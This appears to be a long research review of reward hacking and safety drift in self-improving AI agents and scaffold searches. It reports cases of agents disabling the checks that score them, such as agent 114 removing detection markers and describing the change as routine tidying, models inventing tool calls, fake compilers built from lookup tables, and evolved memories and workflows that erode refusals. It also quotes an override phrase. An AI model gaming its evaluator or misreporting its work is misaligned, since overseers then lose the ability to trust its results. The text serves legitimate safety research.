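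The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents at random with a preference for high scorers, which also selects less strongly for high scores than always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar idea on models that control robots. Spreading the choice over several of 75 candidates helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task success. The Darwin Gödel Machine's final result is still the highest scorer in the archive, so random selection doesn't protect the final choice.

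*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a more careful, pessimistic rule for choosing between answers. It reports that results kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n they rose and then fell. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes Best-of-Tails, which estimates how heavy-tailed the rewards are and adjusts between optimistic and pessimistic selection. Scaffold searches could use similar rules, although 80 candidates provide little information about rare errors.

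### Does a frozen model prevent this?

If RLHF has made a model less likely to cheat, changing the scaffold doesn't remove that tendency from the weights. This is an advantage over weight training, which can change the tendency itself. But the tendency can only affect what the agent does when the scaffold calls the model, and the program that Meta-Harness wrote for ALFWorld never called it. New instructions can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights.

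The edits also come from a model that usually understands what people want from the agent. Unlike random mutation, the model can often distinguish a better search tool from a trick, so instructing it to avoid tricks may lower the 2% in the example. But the same understanding makes exploits easier to find, as the LiveMath shortcut showed. The model can also write a shortcut without recognising it as one, which may have happened with the SWE-bench rule that warned about long patches. Even if the model avoids nearly all exploits, the few that get through matter if the search strongly favours them.

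The theory supports the claims that scaffold search lacks a common brake on drift and that repeated selection can build on an exploit once the search has found one. It doesn't establish that evolved agents are more aggressively optimised than trained ones in general. Weight training also produces reward exploits, as the experiments by Gao and colleagues show, and it can involve far more optimisation than a scaffold search with 80 children. How much the missing brake and repeated selection matter depends on how often edits produce exploits and how many points each exploit is worth.

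### Does selection breed selfish systems?

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a broader argument in 2023 that selection itself makes AI systems dangerous. He argued that competition between companies and countries will subject AI systems to natural selection. Natural selection tends to favour selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives. He therefore expects the AI systems that spread most successfully to be deceptive and power-seeking.

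The argument uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits that caused this difference. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, blind selection favours selfishness, but AI systems are still domesticated in the sense that people control which ones get copied. They include evolutionary algorithms that run in an environment under human control. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people can also breed for aggression.

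Scaffold search fits Lewontin's conditions closely, but it differs from natural selection in other ways:

| Feature | Natural selection | Scaffold search |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Undirected mutations | Edits by a model that has usually read the failures |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | A full copy of the parent, sometimes combined with ideas from other lineages |
| Selection | Survival and reproduction | A score that people chose in advance |
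| Control of copying | The organism reproduces itself | A program outside the agent makes the copies |

An agent in such a search gains nothing from wanting to survive. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents never leave the archive, and a selfish trait would spread only if it also raised the score or came along with an edit that did. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore fits current scaffold searches poorly. Boudry and Friederich's reply is convincing on selfishness but less reassuring about exploits. A dog breeder can see a dog bite and decide not to breed from it, but an automatic search selects only on what the evaluator measures. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that people can select only on "external and visible characters", and they mention crop varieties, such as potatoes, that became poisonous although no breeder wanted that.

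Hendrycks and his critics also discuss whether an intelligent agent could hide its selfishness to survive selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so selection would not explain the selfishness's origin. This is a fair objection to the evolutionary argument, but it doesn't rule out deception that came from the model's training. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, points out that thousands of years of breeding have not removed farm animals' instinct for self-preservation. Similarly, a scaffold search could preserve an unwanted habit in the frozen model without having created it.

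Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems controlled their own copying, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. An agent that could change its own score or rewrite the rule for choosing parents would gain some of that control. Selection would then favour whatever made the agent more likely to be copied, even if it didn't help the people running the search.

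## How often self-improving agents exploit their evaluator

In a side experiment by Zhang and colleagues with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the search produced an agent that earned a perfect score by disabling the check that determined the score. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happens, and researchers have tried to measure the frequency in later studies.

### An agent that removed the markers

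In the experiment, the researchers used the DGM to look for a scaffold that would prevent a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When its context gets very long, the model sometimes writes out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had run and passed, although it had run nothing.

The experiment used a score from 0 to 2, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks, in place of the usual coding score. An agent could earn up to 1 point on a task if its log contained no made-up tool calls, and a second point only if the model had also used tools every time it was called. To detect made-up calls, the scaffold put markers in the log at each real tool call. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a call. The agents couldn't see the checking functions while they edited themselves, and their instructions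 told them not to change the markers. But the code that wrote the markers was part of the scaffold, so the agents could edit it.

In the run of 150 iterations, agent 96 scored 1.67, or 5 of the 6 possible points. Its ancestors first made invented tool calls easier to recognise in the log, then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented call from the model's output. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers the check looked for and recorded tool calls in a different format, so the check could not detect the calls the model still invented. A comment in the new code calls this a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. A search that returns the highest scorer would choose agent 114 over agent 96.

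Zhang and colleagues report that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, so hiding the functions seems to help, but they give no rate for either condition. The experiment was also unusually easy to exploit, because the evaluator depended on markers that the agent produced. In the main DGM runs, the benchmark's tests did not depend on anything in the agent's log.

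### Gains that disappear in realistic use

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measured a related problem on a larger scale. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, a company that builds agents for optimising code, reprint this earlier study of theirs in *SpecBench* (2026). They gave an agent a public score to improve and kept a more realistic score private.

The study used 43 tasks from KernelBench, in which the agent must write a faster GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own. For the private score, the researchers inserted the kernel into the training of complete models and measured how fast the training ran. They also used 10 problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. There, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the private score covered the full set. Three models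 each worked through 100 steps of editing and testing, with three runs of every task in each setting.

The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved but the private one did not. By this measure, 73.8% of the KernelBench results and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench results were hacks. Every model produced hacks, and with the standard agent, KernelBench rates ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

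On KernelBench, a measure of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The abstract calls it the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section describes it as the gap between public and private success rates. The second description fits better, since 57.8% is well below the overall hacking rate on the same benchmark. Under either description, the extra steps raised the public score more often than they produced a useful kernel.

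These numbers include a lot of innocent failure. If an operation takes up a fraction $f$ of the training time and a new kernel performs it $k$ times as fast, the whole training run speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k} .$$

Suppose the operation takes 2% of training time and the new kernel is 1.5 times as fast. Training then runs only 0.7% faster, and a small timing error could make it look slower than before. The study would then count the kernel as reward hacking, although the agent did what the task asked. It also counts kernels that fail when the researchers insert them into a full model, which may be ordinary bugs. On ALE-Bench, a program can simply suit the few visible cases better than the rest. Other failures are more suspicious. For example, a kernel can look fast on its own but be useless for training because it switches off gradients, the calculations a model needs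 to learn.

The researchers also tried having the model review its own history of edits and scores. If the model concluded that the search was exploiting the benchmark, later prompts included a warning. These are the hacking rates with different schedules for the review:

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
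| After each step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Nothing obvious explains why 15% should work when 10% and 20% don't, so some of that drop is probably chance. Reviewing every improvement gave the best result on KernelBench and the worst on ALE-Bench. With only 10 ALE-Bench problems, none of the differences there is very reliable, but self-critique isn't a dependable fix.

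The agents in this study improved kernels and algorithms, while their own scaffold stayed the same. The results are evidence about repeated editing and selection on a score, which scaffold evolution also uses, but they don't show how often agents exploit their evaluator when their scaffold evolves.

### How many of these failures are deliberate

The main experiments in *SpecBench* help separate exploits from ordinary mistakes. Agents had to write 30 programs from a specification, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combined the same features in ways the specification already required. Zhao and colleagues defined the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

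Deliberate exploits were rare in the inspected programs. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One SQL database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

Even under close human supervision throughout, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler that passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, which nobody had noticed because the test suite used during development contained only valid ones. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but it looks more like an omission in the tests.

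The clearest exploit also involved a C compiler. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program and printed the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Exploits can therefore have a large effect even when they are rare, as the selection model with one large exploit predicts.

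AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, has similar problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of its users in mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but gives no rate. One user said the system had invented a new type of list and changed what its length meant. A separate agent looked for known loopholes before each search and caught many of them, but hacks were still common during the search.

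### When agents write their own tests

An agent that writes its own tests can pass by writing easy ones, even unintentionally, without having to find a flaw in someone else's evaluator. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the term "verifier-deployment gap" for the resulting difference between an agent's results on its own tests and its performance in a hidden evaluation.

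Researchers asked seven models to write programs that play five Atari games. Each run lasted ten rounds, and in every round the agent could edit the game-playing program and its tests. The agent saw its scores on its own tests, from 0 to 1. The researchers separately ran the program in the real game under slightly changed conditions, such as controls that sometimes repeat the previous action, and did not show the agent those results.

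All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70. In 15 of them, the final program did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself full marks on every game:

| Game | GPT-5.5's self-score | Its real score | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
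| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

Six of the seven models finished Pong with a score of −21, which means they lost every point. Random play is barely better, so these results mostly show that the agents never found a working strategy, although their tests incorrectly reported success. In other runs, the agent found a good strategy and then lost it. A Breakout program by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00.

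Guo and colleagues then tried two rules for improving the tests. One let the agent change its tests only by making them stricter, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each rule, four of the six models tested had lower real scores on Breakout than they had with no rule. An agent can make a test stricter without making it more like the real game.

The third remedy was an audit outside the agent's control. A fixed program compared each new version with the current one in hidden games and kept the current one if the new version scored clearly worse. The agent saw only whether its new version had been accepted. The final Breakout score rose for all six models, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0. But a smaller experiment with four models gave every method the same number of attempts, and there much of the advantage came from being able to keep the old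 version. The average score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests could reject a change, and 15.4 with the outside audit. An agent's own tests are poor evidence that a program works, but they can apparently catch some changes that make it worse.

The quality of an agent's tests also depends on what the agent knows. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), agents wrote checks to report when their programs failed. On new programs for AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the checks missed 95% of 112 failures. When the agents knew that these checks were the only way to call for a repair, the checks missed essentially none of 122 failures. But more information didn't always help. For two other models, adding a paragraph that was expected to improve the checks made them miss more. Still, at least some of the missed failures come from agents not knowing what their tests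 are for, which is easier to fix than a tendency to cheat.

### Rates from real scaffold searches

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published records of scaffold searches, including the original DGM runs. The study used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to read the edits from each iteration and flag any that broke a rule about how the system runs, scores, selects or records its agents. Overwriting a measured accuracy with 100%, for example, would break such a rule.

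| System | Iterations with at least one flagged edit |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| AFlow, which searches for workflows | 18.3% |

The final best agents still contained some of these edits, an average of 3.5 in the DGM and 5.2 in Hyperagents. Several of the edits had been in the lineage since the first ten iterations.

The audit flagged 63% of the DGM's iterations, but that is not the rate at which the DGM cheated, because the definition applies even to edits that neither raised the score nor were meant to. It covers incomplete records and wrongly attributed results as well as false scores, and 30% of the DGM's flagged edits concerned record-keeping. The auditor also made mistakes in a test with edits that the researchers had planted, finding 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagging 6.3% of the harmless ones. With that false-alarm rate and independent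 errors, it would wrongly flag a change containing ten harmless edits 48% of the time. The planted harmless edits were deliberately similar to the bad ones, so ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms. Still, the audit is a better guide to how many edits a person should review than to how many exploit the evaluator.

A few confirmed cases come from *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves scaffolds for repairing security flaws. In one run, the editing model could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new scaffold that didn't lower the rate of working code. The winning scaffold did well on the security measurement, but the code it wrote was not secure. Other scaffolds were hard-coded for the tasks used in the search. One treated every bug as an out-of-bounds read in code that decodes text.

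Selection on a score can also produce agents that exploit tests less often. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evolved the scaffold of a research agent that optimises code. The agent saw one score while it worked, but the search gave each agent the same budget and selected on a different, hidden score. An agent that exploited the visible score therefore gained no advantage in selection. The search accepted seven improvements in eight days.

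The researchers then tested three agents from the lineage on kernel tasks that had played no part in the search but resembled those in the earlier KernelBench study. The starting agent hacked in 55% of the 38 test cases, an intermediate one in 39% and the final one in 32%. An agent built by hand by Weco AI's engineers hacked in 39%. The final agent hacked in nine fewer cases than the starting agent, which is more convincing than its three-case lead over the hand-built one. One plausible reason for the drop is that the search had added an instruction to every prompt for writing code, reminding the model that a hidden test would judge the result and that it should prefer robust solutions. The researchers did not test which change was responsible.

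This experiment measured how often evolved agents exploit tests in later work, whereas agent 114 exploited the test that selected it. The evolved research agent did alter its own evaluation in one way, by patching a scoring script so that a single failed test case would no longer crash it. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired a broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That seems fair, but the edit also shows that an evolved agent could change how a supposedly separate evaluator behaved.

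### The missing comparison with weight training

None of these studies tests whether scaffold evolution leads to more exploitation than weight training does. Training also produces exploits. Xiaomi's report on its model, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug during reinforcement learning (RL) and used it to pass the tests. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which further RL training raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. But these rates and those for scaffold searches come from different models, tasks and definitions, so comparing them would be meaningless.

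A useful comparison of scaffold search and weight training needs an evaluator with known flaws and a stricter one that neither method can use. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses this design for weight training. It trains small open models on 1,461 programming problems, rewards them with an evaluator they can exploit, and uses a strict evaluator only to check the results. A scaffold search could use the same models, problems and flawed evaluator, with the weights frozen.

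The two methods should then be compared at equal gains on the flawed score. Otherwise, the method that had raised the score further might look worse just because it had optimised more. If $\Delta L$ is the gain on the flawed evaluator and $\Delta S$ the gain on the strict one, the false share of the gain is

$$\frac{\Delta L - \Delta S}{\Delta L} .$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose an evolved scaffold and a trained model each raise the flawed score by 20 points, while the strict score rises by 12 points with the scaffold and 16 with the model. The false shares are then 40% and 20%. In a real comparison, either method could have the larger false share. A scaffold search can rewrite code that the evaluator depends on, as agent 114 did, while training usually involves far more attempts and so more chances to find an exploit.

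Researchers should also inspect the failures, because the false share would include ordinary overfitting too. They could also record how many edits introduce an exploit, which none of these studies measures.

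## What happens to safety behaviour the score does not measure

An evolved agent can become less safe without exploiting its evaluator. It may fix every bug properly and still get worse at something the benchmark never tests, such as refusing to write malware or keeping private data out of its logs. A stricter coding test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code is correct.

### How a search loses behaviour it does not score

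Suppose a scaffold tells the agent to refuse requests for malicious code. A benchmark of ordinary bug reports contains no such requests, so the agent scores the same with or without that instruction. If an edit shortens the prompt and happens to drop the instruction, nothing in the search favours putting it back. If each edit in a lineage has a 3% chance of damaging the behaviour and no edit ever repairs it, the chance of damage within 20 edits is

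$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 0.46 .$$

Some safety behaviour also lowers the score. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting files gets no answer in an automated test, so the attempt may fail. If it does, an edit that removes the question raises the score, so the search keeps the edit. A cautious refusal rule can also lower the score if it sometimes makes the agent refuse legitimate security work. In such cases, a lineage will probably lose the behaviour much sooner than it would through accidental damage alone.

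The frozen model keeps its own safety training, but only experiments can show how well that training holds up inside an evolving scaffold.

### Four routes to misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. It studies changes to four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls models and combines their answers). Changes to the last three alter the scaffold and leave the model's weights frozen.

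Several of the tests use RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code. These are the main results:

| Route | Weights | Agent | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Change | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Malicious code requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | Change | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Malicious code requests refused | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Model | Change | SEAgent, UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
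| Memory | Frozen | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malicious code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory | Frozen | AgentNet's memory, seven models | Harmful shortcuts taken | 0% | 71.8% |
| Workflow | Frozen | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Malicious code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools | Frozen | Eight models that write their own tools | Unsafe reuse of a tool | Not measured | 65.5% |
| Tools | Frozen | Six models that adopt outside tools | Malicious projects rejected | Not measured | 0.3% to 7.3% |

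In the model route, Absolute-Zero sets itself coding problems and trains on them, while SEAgent trains on computer tasks chosen to address its recent failures. All four Absolute-Zero models also became less safe on three general safety benchmarks, by 2.7 to 11.6 points. In a separate run of 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. Before training, SEAgent refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it complied.

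The most striking result for frozen models comes from SE-Agent, which worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate on malicious requests fell by 45 percentage points. The share of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, so in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor produced the harmful result. The "before" agent had no memory, so part of the drop in refusals might come from adding any long coding advice to the prompt, whether or not the agent had evolved it.

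The AgentNet figure needs more caution. For this test, the researchers wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent had learned that reassurance works, and it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The test shows that frozen models copy bad precedents, but not how often an agent would build up such a history by itself. In a simulated service job where the history built up naturally, the agent's safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed after an unreasonable refund earned a high rating.

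The tool tests did not measure behaviour before evolution, so they can't show that evolution made anything worse. In the first test, which had only 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless job and then met a similar but riskier one. For instance, it wrote code to unpack an archive, then received an archive whose file paths could point outside the chosen folder. In the second, the researchers hid malicious code in popular GitHub projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. But the instructions told the models to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers also asked for a safety check, refusal rates rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The original rates therefore mainly reflect what models miss when they aren't asked to check for safety.

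The workflow test is the closest to scaffold evolution as earlier sections describe it. AFlow searched for 20 iterations for a workflow that scored well on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The winner looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and had the model combine them or choose the best. On malicious requests, however, that last step tended to prefer a detailed, working answer. If each answer is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the workflow refuses only when all three are refusals, the refusal rate for independent answers would be

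$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048 ,$$

or 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Real answers to the same request are not independent, so this can't be the whole explanation. But it shows how a feature that sensibly improves coding can remove most refusals without an edit that mentions safety. The share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, which also means that the starting agent was far from safe.

Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow, and that agents trust their past experience too readily and focus too much on the task. Their remedies helped only partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to AFlow's final step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. For the smallest Absolute-Zero model, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers on one benchmark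 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. SE-Agent's model is frozen, so deleting its stored strategies restores the agent that refused 99.4% of the requests.

### Later tests with newer models

Shao and colleagues released the original study in September 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed follow-up. It tested a 2026 model, MiniMax-M2.7, in four agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The model stayed frozen while various methods turned the agents' experience into reusable skills.

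In one example, a user asks for a script that sends local settings files, which can contain passwords, to an outside address, and asks the agent to save it as the standard setup. Much later, when asked only for the standard setup, the agent retrieves the saved skill and sends the files again. The researchers wrote 25 task sequences to test for this. Each contained nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a fresh session where only the saved skills remained.

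In all 21 combinations of agent and method, the agent wrote some unsafe skills, and in 15 it caused harm in the fresh session. Skill evolution made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations but also raised the rate of harm on malicious tasks in 17. Comparing the methods only by usefulness would not have revealed this harm.

The harm came mostly from the malicious tasks. When the researchers replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the fresh session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The follow-up is therefore a weaker replication than it first appears, because it confirms that a frozen model can pass on harm through its scaffold but gives little support to the idea that ordinary work alone makes an agent dangerous. However, a separate test of two combinations found harm in 16.0% of fresh-session tasks without any malicious exposure, and in 35.3% after three malicious tasks.

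Selecting for usefulness didn't always reduce safety. For one agent, controls that removed or edited skills using only information about task success lowered the rate of harm in the fresh session from 21.3% to 8.0%. Perhaps skills with unnecessary harmful steps also tended to work poorly. Controls that also used safety information lowered the rate to 4.0%, but the agent completed fewer of the harmless tasks (40.7%, against 72.0%).

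Two other studies look at honesty. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studies competing agents that refine their own context, and reports that the competition encourages deceptive strategies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies training that changes a model's weights. It found that models trained on conversations favoured by biased users became more dishonest under pressure than those trained on conversations favoured by ordinary users. In that case, optimising for user satisfaction reduced honesty, which satisfaction didn't measure.

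### Why a weighted sum can sell safety

If a search loses what it doesn't score, the obvious reply is to score safety too. The simplest way is to add it to the objective. Let $T$ be the percentage of tasks solved and $S$ the percentage of harmful requests refused. A search might maximise

$$J = 0.7\,T + 0.3\,S .$$

Suppose it has to choose between two edits to the same agent:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Harmful requests refused | Weighted sum | Meets a floor of 95% refused |
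|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 50% | 95% | 63.5 | Yes |
| Edit A | 75% | 60% | 70.5 | No |
| Edit B | 58% | 96% | 69.4 | Yes |

The weighted sum selects edit A, although the edited agent fails to refuse eight times as many harmful requests as its parent. With these weights, each point gained in task success can offset a loss of up to 2.3 points in safety, so a gain of 25 points can offset a loss of 58. With a larger weight on safety, it takes a larger task gain to offset the same loss, but a large enough gain can still do so.

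With a threshold, the search instead maximises $T$ only among scaffolds with $S \ge 95$, so it picks edit B no matter how much edit A improves coding. But a threshold can reject a large gain in $T$ because of a tiny loss in $S$, and somebody has to decide where to set it.

The threshold should also stay fixed. If a rule lets each child's refusal rate fall one percentage point below its parent's, the rate can fall 20 points over 20 edits without breaking the rule. The rule in *DarwinX*, which limits losses relative to the parent, would have this weakness if a search used it for safety.

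An edit that weakens refusals can also pass a safety test by luck. Suppose an edit lowers the agent's true refusal rate to 90%, and the search tests each edit on 100 new harmful requests, passing it if the agent refuses at least 95. The edit has about a 6% chance of passing. If the search proposes 20 such edits, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. A second test on different requests would catch most of the edits that passed by luck.

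### SafeEvolve: searching for safer scaffolds

Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvolve*, combine thresholds with a weighted score. (Mao, Zhao and colleagues also call their controls SafeEvolve, but the two systems are different.) The search can edit a safety prompt and a bank of written skills, while the tools stay fixed. One round works as follows:

1. The agent attempts ordinary tasks, harmful requests, and harmless tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in the material the agent reads. Fixed rules score each attempt for usefulness and safety.
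2. A language model reads a summary of the failures and proposes a change to one component only.
3. The system runs the old and new scaffolds on the same tasks with the same model.
4. It rejects the change if it lets new attacks succeed, increases harmful tool use, or causes a large loss of usefulness or many more invalid tool calls.
5. Changes that pass are ranked by a weighted score, and the average reward must also rise by a set margin.
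6. The system saves an accepted change as a new version, along with the evidence for it and a condition for undoing it.

Limiting each edit to one component makes it easier to tell what caused a change in behaviour, and the saved versions make it possible to restore an earlier one. Over ten rounds, the system accepted five changes, and the skill bank grew from 26 entries to 47.

The weighted reward for attempts with planted instructions shows why step 4 matters. If $U$ and $S$ are the usefulness and safety of one attempt, the reward is

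$$0.25\,U + 0.5\,S + 0.25\,US .$$

When each score is either 0 or 1, an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task safely, 0.5 for staying safe but failing the task, and 0.25 for completing the task but also obeying the attacker. Because an unsafe attempt that completes the task still earns some reward, a change could raise the average reward while letting a few more attacks succeed.

The full method also trains the model's weights, but the researchers tested the evolved skills with a frozen model too. In the table, AgentDojo tests planted instructions and AgentHarm tests harmful requests:

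| Model and method | AgentDojo attacks that succeed | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentHarm harm score | AgentHarm requests refused | AgentHarm score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, start | 2.4% | 59.8% | 56.5 | 29.0% | 83.1 |
| Evolved skills, frozen model | 0.9% | 65.0% | 16.8 | 77.0% | 77.5 |
| Evolved skills and trained weights | 0.8% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 83.8% | 71.3 |
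| Qwen3-4B, start | 13.4% | 44.3% | 35.0 | 7.4% | 43.6 |
| Evolved skills, frozen model | 2.0% | 49.5% | 15.2 | 22.9% | 50.5 |
| Evolved skills and trained weights | 2.4% | 60.8% | 15.5 | 71.9% | 63.4 |

For Qwen3.5-4B, the frozen version achieved about 90% of the full method's reduction in harm. Training the weights on the same kind of reward without the evolved skills raised the harm score to 63.8. These results are good evidence that a search that scores safety can make a scaffold safer, but they come from two small models and a search aimed at safety. Nobody has yet shown that the same checks would preserve safety during a long search for better coding.

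The checks also failed in one of the paper's own experiments. When the system kept changing the skills during weight training, Qwen3.5-4B's harm score ended at 27.0 instead of 12.3. Qwen3-4B's ended at 41.0 instead of 15.5, worse than at the start, and the model refused only 6.3% of harmful requests. Each accepted change had passed the internal tests, but they evidently missed part of what AgentHarm measures. Mao, Qu and colleagues conclude that reliable gains need stronger checks.

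### A safety score is also a target

A search can exploit a safety score like any other, most easily by finding an agent that does very little. In the *SafeEvolve* experiments, a rival training method called AgentAlign cut Qwen3-4B's harm score to 2.9, the lowest for that model, and raised refusals to 87.5%. But the model's score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks fell from 43.6 to 15.8, and it completed 18.6% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, down from 44.3%. A search that scored only harm would favour this agent, but requiring a minimum level of usefulness would rule it out.

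An agent can also learn to pass the safety test without learning to handle similar attacks. A skill that checks for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will stop attacks that use those words but miss paraphrases. On a benchmark not used in its search or training, the full SafeEvolve method cut successful attacks through planted instructions from 10.5% to 0.5%. When the attacker's text was in the prompt itself, it cut them only from 89.3% to 71.9%. Mao, Qu and colleagues recommend independent checks, along with evaluators and safety limits that the agent can't rewrite. Some safety tests also have to be kept out of the search, as with coding benchmarks.

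## How people can oversee a search they do not review step by step

A scaffold search leaves a readable record of every edit and the agent it came from. A reviewer who suspects an evolved scaffold of cheating can search it for the name of a test file, delete the suspicious lines and run the agent again. Weight training leaves no readable record because each update slightly changes a huge set of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the model has learned.

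### Whether optimised prompts state their exploits

This advantage depends on the text describing what the agent has learned to do. Biddulph and Carroll, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, a paper they summarised on the forum LessWrong and updated in June 2026, tested this with the prompt search GEPA. They ran it in three settings with deliberately flawed rewards:

- In a multiple-choice exam, half of the questions included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
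- Simulated users asked about dubious ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with those who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past.
- The model built chains of linked words and then criticised its own work. A grader read the criticism, so admitting a weak link could cost marks.

The researchers compared the evolved prompts with the written reasoning of models that had learned through reinforcement learning (RL) to exploit the same rewards. Most of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described it openly. In all three settings, RL-trained models that exploited the reward at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. One evolved prompt told the model to check the user's history, then debunk the idea if the user tended to consult professionals and confirm it if the user tended to act on advice without review. The RL-trained models very rarely mentioned treating the two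 groups differently.

Readable text is also easy to correct. When a language model deleted the passages that described the exploit, exploitation fell and performance on the true goal generally rose. A person could also make these deletions, since each search produces only one final prompt.

The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because the researchers chose settings in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing. In two of the three settings, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as RL, so some of what RL learned may be hard to put into words. A prompt also may not mention a bad habit the model already has. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model often skipped the self-criticism even before any optimisation, so the evolved prompts did not need an instruction to skip it. An evolved scaffold could likewise rely on a habit of its frozen model.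 Biddulph and Carroll expect whole scaffolds to be as readable as prompts, but they tested only prompts.

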